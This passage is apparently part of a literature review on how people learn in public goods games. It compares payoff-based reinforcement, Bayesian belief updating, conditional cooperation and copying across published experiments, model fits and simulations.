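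In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report that at the lower r, average contributions fell similarly whether or not people knew the game, from 40–50% to about 15%. Trial and error could therefore explain contributions in the standard game, but different processes can produce the same average.

Nax and colleagues therefore looked at how individuals changed their contributions. In the black box, people changed their contribution 77% of the time after their earnings fell and 67% of the time otherwise. These changes averaged 11.4 coins in size after a fall and 9.2 otherwise. People also tended to reverse changes that seemed to have lowered their earnings. Those who had raised their contribution and then earned less cut it by 6.5 coins on average, compared with 1.6 if their earnings had not fallen.

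The same patterns appeared when people knew the rules and saw what others did. Nax and colleagues take this as evidence that people still use payoff-based learning when they have full information. But much of this evidence is ambiguous. Earnings in the standard game usually fall because others have given less, so a conditional cooperator would also react when earnings fall.

When a player cuts their contribution and earns less anyway, reinforcement learning predicts that they will give more in the next round. Conditional cooperation predicts that they will cut further, because with r = 1.6 their earnings fall only if the others gave much less. In the black box, people's next contribution rose by about 3 coins more after a cut that coincided with lower earnings than after one that didn't. With the rules and contributions visible, the difference was only half a coin and statistically indistinguishable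 from zero. So either reinforcement is weaker when people can see the group, or something like conditional cooperation offsets it. However, the data also include the games with r = 6.4, where a cut lowers a player's earnings whatever the others do, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts.

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West reach a firmer conclusion in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015). They report that a rule aimed at maximising personal income best explains individual choices, and that conditional cooperation disappears when the consequences of cooperating are clearer. Players responded to their partners' contributions only when they could not also see their partners' earnings. Someone who matches others' contributions out of fairness would have no reason to stop after seeing their earnings.

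### Why contributions fall faster in some games

If people learn from their own earnings, they should learn faster when those earnings depend more on what they do. Burton-Chellew and West turned this idea into a measure they call influence, the share of a player's possible range of earnings that the player controls. With m for the marginal per capita return, influence in a linear game is:

(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + m(G − 1))

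In the four-player game with a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. A higher return or a larger group lowers influence and makes the cost of contributing harder to notice, so payoff-based learning predicts a slower decline in both cases.

| Type of player | Higher return per token | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learners | Slower decline | Slower decline |
| Conditional cooperators who match contributions | No effect | No effect |
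| Altruists who persist when their gifts do more good in total | Slower decline | Slower decline |
| Bayesians who count contributors and give slightly less than they expect | No effect | Faster decline |

Burton-Chellew and West did not test the Bayesians in the table. The prediction for them follows from the weight they give new evidence, which grows with the number of people they observe. With a Beta(2,2) prior, they give the first round a weight of 33% in a group of three and 73% in a group of twelve. Bayesians in large groups should therefore learn sooner that others give less than they expected.

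Before turning to published games, Burton-Chellew and West tested the prediction with 216 people in black-box games. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Influence was only 11–12% in groups of twelve with the same return and in groups of three with a return of 0.8, and contributions in both ended at just over 50%.

The people in those difficult conditions needed more time. In the 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden partners with computers that chose at random, and let some people play for 40 rounds. The table gives average inputs in the final round. The last two columns give what people then said was the best amount to put in. All amounts are out of 20 coins.

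| Difficult condition | Final input, 16 rounds | Final input, 40 rounds | Stated best input, 16 rounds | Stated best input, 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, return of 0.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 3.5 |
| Twelve players, return of 0.4 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

People seem to be rather inefficient at this kind of learning. If a player in the twelve-person box chose inputs at random for 16 rounds and fitted a straight line to the results, the line would correctly slope downwards about 96% of the time. Yet the average input in that box had hardly changed after 16 rounds.

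The 237 published games followed the pattern that payoff-based learning predicts. Contributions fell more slowly when groups were larger or the return was higher, and influence predicted the speed of the decline better than group size and return did separately. This is evidence against players being conditional cooperators who only match contributions, or Bayesians who learn faster in larger groups. It isn't evidence against their being Bayesians who give every round the same weight regardless of group size, although such players would need another reason to respond to the return.

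Altruism could be that reason. An altruist who cares about the total benefit to others should also persist longer in large groups with high returns, so the direction of the two effects doesn't rule out altruism. Burton-Chellew and West reject this explanation because it fitted the data much worse than influence did. They also compared 14 combinations of group size, return and round to find the strongest alternative, and the best one again used both group size and return.

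Their tests assume that the mix of conditional cooperators and free riders is the same in every game. If people match others more closely when giving costs less, belief updating would also produce a slower decline in contributions at high returns. The data are averages for whole experiments, so they can't show whether individuals behave this way.

Players' influence over their own payoffs may also help explain why equal pairs kept contributing in Wang and colleagues' Beijing experiment and groups of four did not. This influence was 20% in the pairs and 33% in the groups, so it was harder for the pairs to learn that giving was costly. Reciprocating is also easier with a single partner, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

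### Paying money to computers

When Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants played with computers, no other person could gain or lose. The computers chose at random, and the instructions made this clear. Even so, 82% of participants contributed something in the round before the main game, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. In the first round with people, the average was about 47%.

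Contributions were only about 6 percentage points higher with human partners than with computers, but everyone faced the computers first, so some people may have repeated a number they had just chosen. After the main game, contributions to computers had fallen to between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback people had seen.

At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should base their contribution on what others contribute. The correct answer is no, because keeping a token always earns 0.6 more than contributing it. 25% of participants answered correctly, 53% answered "yes", 19% "sometimes" and 3% "do not know". Guessing among the four options would also produce 25% correct answers, but it would not produce 53% "yes" answers.

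Players whose contribution schedules rise with the contributions of others may value fairness, but selfish players would fill in the same schedule if they thought the most profitable contribution depended on what others give. These selfish players may be treating the linear game as if it were a step-level game, where the most profitable contribution does depend on what others give.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin point out that the shares answering "yes" and "no" resemble the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free riders, which were 55% and 23% in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment. They suggest that these types may reflect differences in understanding. The similar percentages are weak evidence for this because they come from different samples. Andreozzi and colleagues cite earlier experiments that provide stronger evidence. In one, the conditional cooperators were those who seemed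 unable to distinguish computers from humans. In others, people adjusted their contributions to random numbers or to what unrelated groups had given.

These results are consistent with people updating their beliefs about their group. A confused player could follow Bayes' rule perfectly and then act on the resulting belief for a mistaken reason. If that is common, belief updating affects contributions in the laboratory partly because people misunderstand the game, and its effect should shrink as they come to understand it.

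However, contributions to computers probably overestimate confusion. Among participants who answered the final question correctly, 69% had given money to the computers before the main game, and 49% still gave afterwards. Some of them may have contributed out of habit, or because they thought the experimenters expected it. Burton-Chellew and West concede that games with computers can't rule out an urge to help even a machine.

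When asked about their motives in the rounds with people, 54% of participants said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 6% said they had wanted to earn more than others. The other 40% chose a social motive, with 28% wanting equal outcomes and 12% putting the group's earnings first. In *Confusion about money*, a University of Oxford news article on the 2015 study, Narain quotes Burton-Chellew's caution that the results "do not necessarily mean that humans are selfish".

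### The case for conditional cooperation

Control questions, which ask people to calculate earnings in made-up examples, are weak evidence that participants understand the game. Researchers who interpret contributions as a social preference usually reply that participants had to pass these questions before playing. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin used the same questions as Fischbacher and Gächter and showed the correct answers to anyone who failed twice, and three quarters of their participants still didn't give the right answer at the end. A person can calculate the payoff from a given set of contributions without noticing that a lower contribution always pays more.

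All the participants in Andreozzi and colleagues' study answered the control questions correctly and practised for four rounds against computers, yet many of the apparent reciprocators still became selfish. Their first choices had not seemed confused, so researchers cannot identify confused players just by looking for erratic choices.

Stable schedules are better evidence. If schedules reflect mistakes that experience corrects, those from the end of a session should be more selfish than those from the beginning, but in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment they were about the same. This result is compatible with payoff-based learning if people learn to give less without learning why. Reinforcement learning works like this, because it strengthens or weakens an action without teaching the player how the payoffs arise. The answers to the final question in Lausanne fit this idea, since most people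 still misunderstood the payoffs after nine rounds. But accepting this explanation means giving up the claim that contributions fall because people come to understand the game.

The restart effect is harder to explain. Contributions briefly recover when experimenters surprise participants by announcing a new series of rounds after cooperation has collapsed. A pure reinforcement learner should carry on as before, because the announcement does not change what past actions earned. A naive Bayesian should also carry on, having learned nothing new about the group's contributions. The recovery makes more sense if people hope that others will treat the announcement as a fresh start, or think that giving early will encourage others to give.

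Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, attributes the recovery in contributions after a restart to both self-interest and false beliefs about payoffs. Part of his evidence comes from games that people played with computers that reproduced human decisions, so altruism towards partners could not be the motive. A broad theory that players are confused and self-interested can therefore account for the recovery, but only if it adds foresight or mistaken reasoning to learning from past payoffs.

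The strongest support for conditional cooperation comes from experiments that group cooperative people together. Andreozzi and colleagues note that contributions commonly stay high in such groups. Burton-Chellew and West object that sorting people can change which contributions pay best. This is a serious problem if people know that generous players will get generous partners. But if the experimenter sorts people once without telling them, free riding pays exactly as much as before, so payoff-based learning should still reduce contributions. Payoff-based learning could then explain the high contributions only if the sorted cooperators learn slowly, or if high earnings in a generous group keep rewarding them for giving.

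### Seeing who earns the most

Conditional cooperators who understand the linear game learn nothing new from a list of everyone's earnings, because they can calculate the earnings from the contributions. Players who copy high earners can use the list to see whom to copy. Nax and colleagues found that, in the games with r = 1.6, people contributed less when they saw these earnings than when they saw only contributions.

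Burton-Chellew and West found that, in published experiments too, contributions generally fell faster or sooner when players could see what others in their group earned. In the 27 games that displayed this information, influence no longer had a statistically significant effect on the speed of decline. This is consistent with copying, because the earnings gap between a contributor and a free rider in the same group does not depend on how noisy a player's own earnings are. But players may also realise from this information that whoever gives least always earns most, and stop contributing without copying anyone.

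Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West examined social learning more directly in 2017 and found that cooperation was lowest when participants could observe how successful people behaved. In Figure ESM1 from *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation*, the median contribution fell below 3 of 20 units in every treatment with feedback, and reached zero in five of the eight social-learning treatments. Social information never raised cooperation, so the participants showed little sign of copying generous people.

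The 2017 study also shows that such data can suggest copying or conditional cooperation where there is none. *Figure ESM4 from Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation* covers 288 people who received no information between rounds. Those who had given less than their groupmates tended to give more next time, even though they could not know that they were below average. Part of the reason is that people who have just given nothing can only move up, while those who have just given everything can only move down. If a person picks a number from 0 to 20 at random every round, a contribution of 18 will on average be followed by one of 10. That looks like a generous player adjusting to a less generous group, so researchers need a no-information treatment to measure how much of the movement is real imitation.

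*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* also suggests that people attend to success. In its online experiment, contributions were more consistent with copying high earners than with copying prestigious people or the majority. There was some evidence that people cooperated less when they could see how much their peers cooperated.

Researchers have also tested the lattice models with people, mainly in two-player games on networks. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had people play a spatial prisoner's dilemma because the models' predictions depend heavily on the network and the update rule. The review of reinforcement learning in evolutionary games reports that people often base their choices on what others do instead of what they earn. If so, the Fermi rule describes human behaviour poorly.

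These network experiments can't show how people behave in a public goods group. Cooperators on a network can earn the most when they cluster together, but people who copy higher earners within a single group can only learn to give less.

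## Fitting rival learning models to the same human choices

In most experiments, people saw both what the others gave and what they earned. Researchers can still use these data to compare learning rules if they write each rule as a model that predicts every choice and check which model predicts best. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* sorts current models of this kind into two main classes, reinforcement learning and Bayesian models. Copying, the usual rule in simulations, belongs to neither class, and few of these comparisons include it.

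### How a comparison works

People don't follow rules exactly, so a model has to give every possible choice some probability. Suppose someone contributes twice and then free rides, and a model gave these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The product, 0.224, is the model's likelihood. A model that treats each choice as a coin toss would have a likelihood of 0.125. To fit a model, researchers adjust its parameters, such as the weight on new evidence, to maximize the likelihood.

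A model with more parameters usually fits better, even if the extra parameters only capture accidents in the data. Researchers guard against this in two ways. They can fit the model to some of the choices and test it on the rest, or they can penalise each parameter. With k parameters, n choices and likelihood L, the two common penalised scores are:

- Akaike information criterion (AIC) = 2k − 2 ln L
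- Bayesian information criterion (BIC) = k ln n − 2 ln L

Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the AIC if it raises ln L by more than 1. With 1,900 choices, it has to raise ln L by more than 3.8 to improve the BIC, so the model with the lowest AIC may not have the lowest BIC.

Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of choices in which the person took the option the model rated most probable. Accuracy is easier to understand, but it counts a correct prediction the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

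### Why different rules make similar predictions

As in the Lausanne experiment, players who know their own contribution and earnings can work out what the others gave. A reinforcement model and a model of conditional cooperation therefore use the same information, and differ only in how they predict people will respond to it.

The table shows what three kinds of player would do next in the four-player game with 20 tokens and r = 1.6. The belief learner matches the contribution they expect from others, the reinforcement learner aspires to 18 tokens, and the copier imitates only people who earned more.

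| Player gave | Each of the others gave | Player earned | Belief learner | Reinforcement learner | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 32 | Gives a lot | Gives a lot | Gives a lot |
| 20 | 0 | 8 | Gives less | Gives less | Gives less |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | Gives little | Gives little | Gives little |
| 0 | 20 | 44 | Gives more | Gives little | Gives little |

Only the last row, a free rider in a generous group, distinguishes the belief learner from the other two, and no row distinguishes reinforcement from copying. A data set with few free riders in generous groups therefore gives little evidence about which rule people use, however many choices it contains.

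### A Bayesian planner in a threshold game

*Modeling other minds* (Khalvati, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared a Bayesian model with reinforcement learning in the step-level game that Park and colleagues also studied. Groups of five needed either two or four contributions to produce the public good. Players saw how many people had contributed but not who.

Twenty-nine students in Parma each played 12 games of 15 rounds with this feedback. A computer program secretly played the other four group members, imitating data from an earlier experiment and responding partly to the participant's last choice. When the group needed two contributions, participants contributed 33% of the time and their groups succeeded in 87% of rounds. When it needed four, participants contributed 55% of the time and their groups succeeded in 36% of rounds.

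The Bayesian model treats the group as copies of one average member, who contributes with an unknown probability. It updates a Beta distribution by counting contributors and free riders, with a decay rate that makes older rounds count for less. Unlike the naive Bayesian model, it also counts the player's own choice. It assumes the other members learn from the group in the same way, so a player who contributes now makes them more likely to contribute later.

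The model then plans by working out the best choice for every possible belief in the last round, then in the round before, and so on back to the present. When the group needs two contributions, the planner free rides if it expects very few or many, like the selfish player in the earlier step-level example. When the group needs four, the planner free rides only if it expects too few.

Khalvati and colleagues compared this planner with a Q-learner and a two-factor model, which predicts each choice from the player's own last choice and the number of others who contributed. They fitted every model separately to each person. For the last column of the table, they fitted each model to 11 of a person's games and predicted the choices in the twelfth.

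| Model | Parameters per person | Accuracy on fitted games | Accuracy on a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planner | 3 | 84% | 77% |
| Q-learning | 5 | 79% | 73% |
| Two-factor model | 3 | 78% | 47% |

The two-factor model predicted choices in new games less accurately than a coin toss, mainly because it had no information about the threshold, so it is a poor rival. The planner's lead over Q-learning is more interesting but small. It is four percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 8), or about seven of the 168 choices predicted for each person.

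A baseline that always guesses a person's more common choice at each threshold would be right at least 68% of the time, based on the averages and spreads that Khalvati and colleagues report and assuming the two thresholds came up equally often. The planner improves on that, but much of its 77% accuracy reflects who tends to contribute and at which threshold.

The Q-learner was also very simple. It kept one score for contributing and one for free riding, and did not distinguish cooperative groups from selfish ones or take later rounds into account. Q-learners like those of Zheng and colleagues do both, and might have predicted people's choices better.

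#### Separating planning from updating

The planner both updates a belief and plans ahead, so its success could come from either. Khalvati and colleagues tested a version that plans ahead but never updates its belief, and accuracy fell from 84% to 66%.

The earlier calculation for this game showed that a selfish player who updates beliefs but considers only the current round would always free ride. That prediction would be right 67% of the time at the lower threshold and 45% at the higher one, or about 56% overall. By this measure, planning improves predictive accuracy more than updating does.

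But the 56% figure is for a player with no social motives. Someone who likes helping the group could contribute without looking ahead. Khalvati and colleagues found no improvement when they gave their planner a higher value for the group reward, but this doesn't show how well such a motive could replace planning. Park and colleagues provide better evidence, because their one-round model allowed for altruism and still fitted worse than the one that included future rewards.

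The planner also fitted the choices better when it planned as if the game had 50 rounds instead of 15. A player who planned for the real ending would free ride in the last round, and participants often didn't. With a horizon that long, the planner's best response to a given belief hardly changes from round to round, so it behaves like someone with a fixed habit of contributing at certain beliefs. The choices alone therefore cannot show whether participants were calculating anything. Khalvati and colleagues suggest that people use a long horizon because it saves them from recalculating, or because in ordinary life there is nearly always another interaction.

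The fitted beliefs moved surprisingly little. For most participants, the starting values of a and b added up to between 80 and 240, as if the participants had already seen that many decisions. At the median decay rate of 0.97, this gives new evidence in the first round a weight of only 2–6%, compared with about 42% for Fischbacher and Gächter's participants, who reported their beliefs. In the middle of the fitted range, the prior would still make up more than 60% of the belief after 15 rounds.

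Yet freezing the belief lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points, probably because the planner switches abruptly from contributing to free riding when its belief crosses a boundary, so a tiny change can reverse its choice. That makes the model sensitive to recent rounds even when its belief is nearly constant. Nobody asked the participants what they expected, so we don't know whether their beliefs were this stable. Fitting the planner to choices and reported beliefs together would be a much harder test.

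### The case for reinforcement

Horita and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with conditional cooperation in a linear game. They were interested in moody conditional cooperation, in which people cooperate more after others have cooperated and after they themselves have. In earlier experiments, people who had just defected did not respond to others' cooperation, or even cooperated less after seeing more of it.

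The 200 participants, students at Hokkaido University, played two games in groups of four, each for 20 rounds. One was a public goods game with 25 yen a round and r = 1.6. The other was a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator paid 15 yen and each of the other three received 10 yen. Half of the participants kept the same partners, and the computer reshuffled the others every round.

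Horita and colleagues fitted four models:

- Conditional cooperation, which predicts a choice from what the others did in the last round.
- Moody conditional cooperation, which adds the player's own last choice.
- The Bush–Mosteller rule, which compares each payoff with an aspiration level.
- The Roth–Erev rule, which keeps a score for every possible contribution and favours those with high scores.

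The next table gives the model with the best AIC in each case.

| Game | Same partners | Reshuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplayer prisoner's dilemma | Roth–Erev | Bush–Mosteller |
| Public goods game | Moody conditional cooperation | A reinforcement model |

Plain conditional cooperation came last of the four models in every case. In the public goods game, however, the other three had errors of about the same average size. Horita and colleagues reasonably conclude that reinforcement explains the data roughly as well as moody conditional cooperation does.

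The reshuffled games may be more informative because what players saw was no longer tied to what they had earned. The screen showed what a player's new partners had done in their previous groups, while the player's last earnings had come from a game with different people. Reinforcement learning scored better in these games.

A problem with the fitted Bush–Mosteller model, however, is that its aspiration level was below 10 yen, the lowest payoff possible in either game, so every outcome counted as satisfying. In the simulations of Ezaki and colleagues, players became conditional cooperators because giving satisfied them in generous groups and disappointed them in stingy ones. Players in the fitted model are never disappointed, so every outcome reinforces their last choice, and a higher payoff reinforces it more.

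A reinforcement learning model can fit well even if nobody learns. Horita and colleagues used one set of parameters for all 100 people in each treatment. If half of those people always gave everything and the other half always gave nothing, a model that builds up a record of each player's past choices would soon predict both halves almost perfectly. Plain conditional cooperation would not, because it doesn't use that record. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from lasting differences between people.

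The case that best separates the rules was also evidence against reinforcement learning. People who had given little contributed more if their groupmates had been generous, with a correlation of 0.33 among fixed partners and 0.21 among reshuffled ones. A satisfied reinforcement learner should instead have become more likely to give little again. Horita and colleagues report that simulations of their fitted models still reproduced the overall pattern, perhaps because generous and stingy players ended up in different situations, which again suggests that matching average behaviour is a weak test.

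Horita and colleagues tested another payoff-based rule, directional learning, in which a player who gave more and was well rewarded gives more again. It had the worst AIC of all the models in both versions of the public goods game. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West had favoured a rule of this kind, but they used regressions to test whether each rule helped to explain changes in contributions. Horita and colleagues think this difference in method explains most of the disagreement.

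### Which rules could produce moody cooperation

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) used simulations to study the same pattern. Each of the 1,000 simulated players had about ten neighbours and chose one action towards all of them. Cooperating with a neighbour cost 0.5 and gave that neighbour 1.5, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 3.

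Every player was a moody conditional cooperator from the start, with three personal settings. These were the probability of cooperating after defecting, the probability of cooperating again after cooperating, and how much the second probability rose with the share of cooperative neighbours. Players then changed their settings using one of several update rules. Cimini and Sánchez looked for rules that kept the settings close to those seen in large experiments, produced a similar level of cooperation, and gave the same result on every network, as the experiments had.

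| Update rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Fermi rule, little noise | Everyone defects |
| Fermi rule, a lot of noise | Cooperation stays near its starting level |
| Copying the highest earner | Cooperation depends on the network |
| Copying a random neighbour | Cooperation stays near its starting level on average |
| Best response to the neighbours' last actions | Everyone defects |
| Reinforcement, aspiration between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation | About 30% cooperate on every network |

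Only reinforcement learning met all the conditions. Under the copying rules, one player's settings usually took over the whole population, and which ones survived varied from run to run. Reinforcement learners kept their individual differences but clustered around settings like those estimated from people. Real groups contain some committed free riders, and when 20% of the players always defected, cooperation fell to 25% but the learners' settings hardly changed.

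The result depended on the aspiration level. Players who were satisfied with less than the payoff for mutual defection all ended up defecting when their neighbours changed every round. But the fitted model suggests that Horita and colleagues' participants had even lower aspirations. The two studies therefore support different versions of reinforcement learning.

Cimini and Sánchez did not fit their models to individual choices, because the data on single participants were too noisy. Their test of belief learning was also limited, because their belief-based rule was best response, and a selfish player's best response in this game is to defect whatever the neighbours do. They also tried a mixture of belief learning and reinforcement, and attributed its agreement with the experiments to the reinforcement part. They did not test a Bayesian model in which players want to match others.

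Their results also conflict with the more favourable account of copying in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, which cites experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving up to 38% unexplained. But with only two actions to choose from, people often do the same as a neighbour without copying. The 62% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often this would happen by chance.

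### People who keep switching

The models so far assume that a person wants the same thing throughout a game. Hausladen and colleagues dropped this assumption. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would make a person's behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts behaviour from known rewards. In their version, a person can have more than one set of rewards, called intentions, and switch between them from round to round.

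They applied it to 50,390 choices by 2,938 people in published linear games. First they grouped people whose contributions followed similar paths, even if the turning points came in different rounds. In the standard ten-round games they found six groups, including steady free riders, steady cooperators and people who gave nearly everything until they suddenly stopped. They then fitted the model with two intentions, which they interpret as cooperating and defecting.

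One group, the Switchers, made up 21.4% of participants. They had roughly a 50% chance of changing intention each round, and their contributions correlated only weakly with those of their groupmates (0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else). Earlier studies put 18.5% to 32% of people in leftover categories such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues argue that many of these people were experimenting, and that a partner who waits may see them return to cooperation.

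That may be too generous. If someone has a 50% chance of switching between two intentions, their intention in one round gives no information about their intention in the next. The model also predicted the Switchers' choices in the ten-round games much less well than those of the steady free riders. Confusion, boredom and deliberate experimentation could all produce this pattern.

The two checks against extra parameters also give conflicting results here. Adding a second intention improved predictions of held-out choices but raised the BIC by 75, and a higher BIC counts against a model. Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions because adding the second brought the largest gain in prediction and the smallest rise in BIC.

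Switchers were also rarer in longer games, falling from 41% of participants over seven rounds to none over 30. People may settle down with experience, but group size could also explain the difference. All the seven-round data came from one study with groups of 10, 40 or 100, and 456 of the 628 Switchers came from these games. In a group of 100, the others' average barely changes and a player can hardly influence it, so players have little to learn from or respond to.

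Hausladen and colleagues did not compare their model with Bayesian updating or copying, so their study doesn't show which rule people use. It does cast doubt on whether one rule with one set of parameters can describe everyone. A rule fitted to steady free riders and Switchers together would describe average behavior, which may not match that of any actual player.

### Two paths in Honduran villages

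Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025) make a similar point in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, using 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, with 12 lempiras a round and r = 2. The stakes were high, since the game paid between 98 and 290 lempiras and people there typically earn about 50 a day. After each round, players saw their group's result and their own earnings.

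Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, but the differences between people grew. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a model in which each player is in a hidden low or high state. People in the low state gave about 4 lempiras and those in the high state about 9. Players' chance of staying in the same state from one round to the next was 99.1% for low and 97.4% for high. Over the nine steps of a session, about 8% of people who start low would leave that state at least once, compared with 21% of those who start high.

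This is hard to reconcile with a single learning rule that pulls everyone towards the same level. It could come from conditional cooperators whose early experiences send them in different directions, or from two kinds of people who hardly learn at all. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because most of the unexplained variation was between individuals and little was between villages.

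The evidence for a tipping point is weaker. Papamichalis and colleagues report that villages were likely to finish high if about 60% of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round. Across all villages, the share of players above that level fell from 59% to 48% during the session. If finishing high means that most players are still above 5.75, a village that started at 60% and followed the average decline would end close to the dividing line even without a tipping point. Individual contributions also tended to rise when they were below 5.75 and fall when they were above it, which moves players towards the middle rather than apart, as a tipping point would.

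Papamichalis and colleagues also estimate that people raised their contributions by about 1 lempira for each extra lempira their groupmates had given on average in the previous round. To isolate the causal effect, they used the groupmates' contributions from two rounds earlier as an instrument. But players may still have been reacting to those earlier contributions, so the instrument could affect giving directly. A different model of the same data showed almost no response to groupmates. Even if the larger estimate is right, it doesn't favour belief updating over reinforcement, because generous groupmates also raise a player's earnings.

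Copying is the only one of the three rules that the researchers calibrated to these data. They used a Fermi-type process with two adjustable parameters and compared it with how people moved between the low and high states over the session. It predicted that 64% of people who started high would stay there, close to the 69% who did. But it also predicted that 35% of those who started low would move up, when only 18% did. The researchers suggest that reputation or differences between people keep low contributors where they are. The process summarized the transitions without using the game's actual payoffs, so its failure is only mild evidence against copying. Players also had no list of individual earnings to help them choose whom to copy.

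### The comparisons side by side

None of these studies fitted belief updating, copying and reinforcement to the same people's choices in a public goods game. Cimini and Sánchez came closest to including all three, but in simulations of two-player dilemmas.

| Study | Game | Data | Rules compared | Better-fitting rule | All three included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalvati and colleagues | Step-level game, groups of five | Choices of 29 people | Bayesian planning, Q-learning, two-factor model | Bayesian planning, by 4 points on new games | No, copying missing |
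| Horita and colleagues | Linear game, groups of four | Choices of 200 people | Two forms of conditional cooperation, three of reinforcement | Moody conditional cooperation with fixed partners, reinforcement with reshuffled ones | No, copying and Bayesian updating missing |
| Horita and colleagues | Multiplayer prisoner's dilemma, groups of four | Choices of the same 200 people | Two forms of conditional cooperation, two of reinforcement | Reinforcement | No, copying and Bayesian updating missing |
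| Cimini and Sánchez | Prisoner's dilemma on networks | Average patterns from earlier experiments | Five forms of copying, best response, reinforcement | Reinforcement | Partly, beliefs only through selfish best response |
| Hausladen and colleagues | Linear games, groups of 3 to 100 | Choices of 2,938 people | Inverse reinforcement learning with one to five intentions | Two intentions chosen, though BIC favours one | No, copying and Bayesian updating missing |
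| Papamichalis and colleagues | Linear game, groups of five | Low and high states of 2,591 people | Copying only | No rival tested; copying predicted too many moves from low to high | No, Bayesian updating and reinforcement missing |
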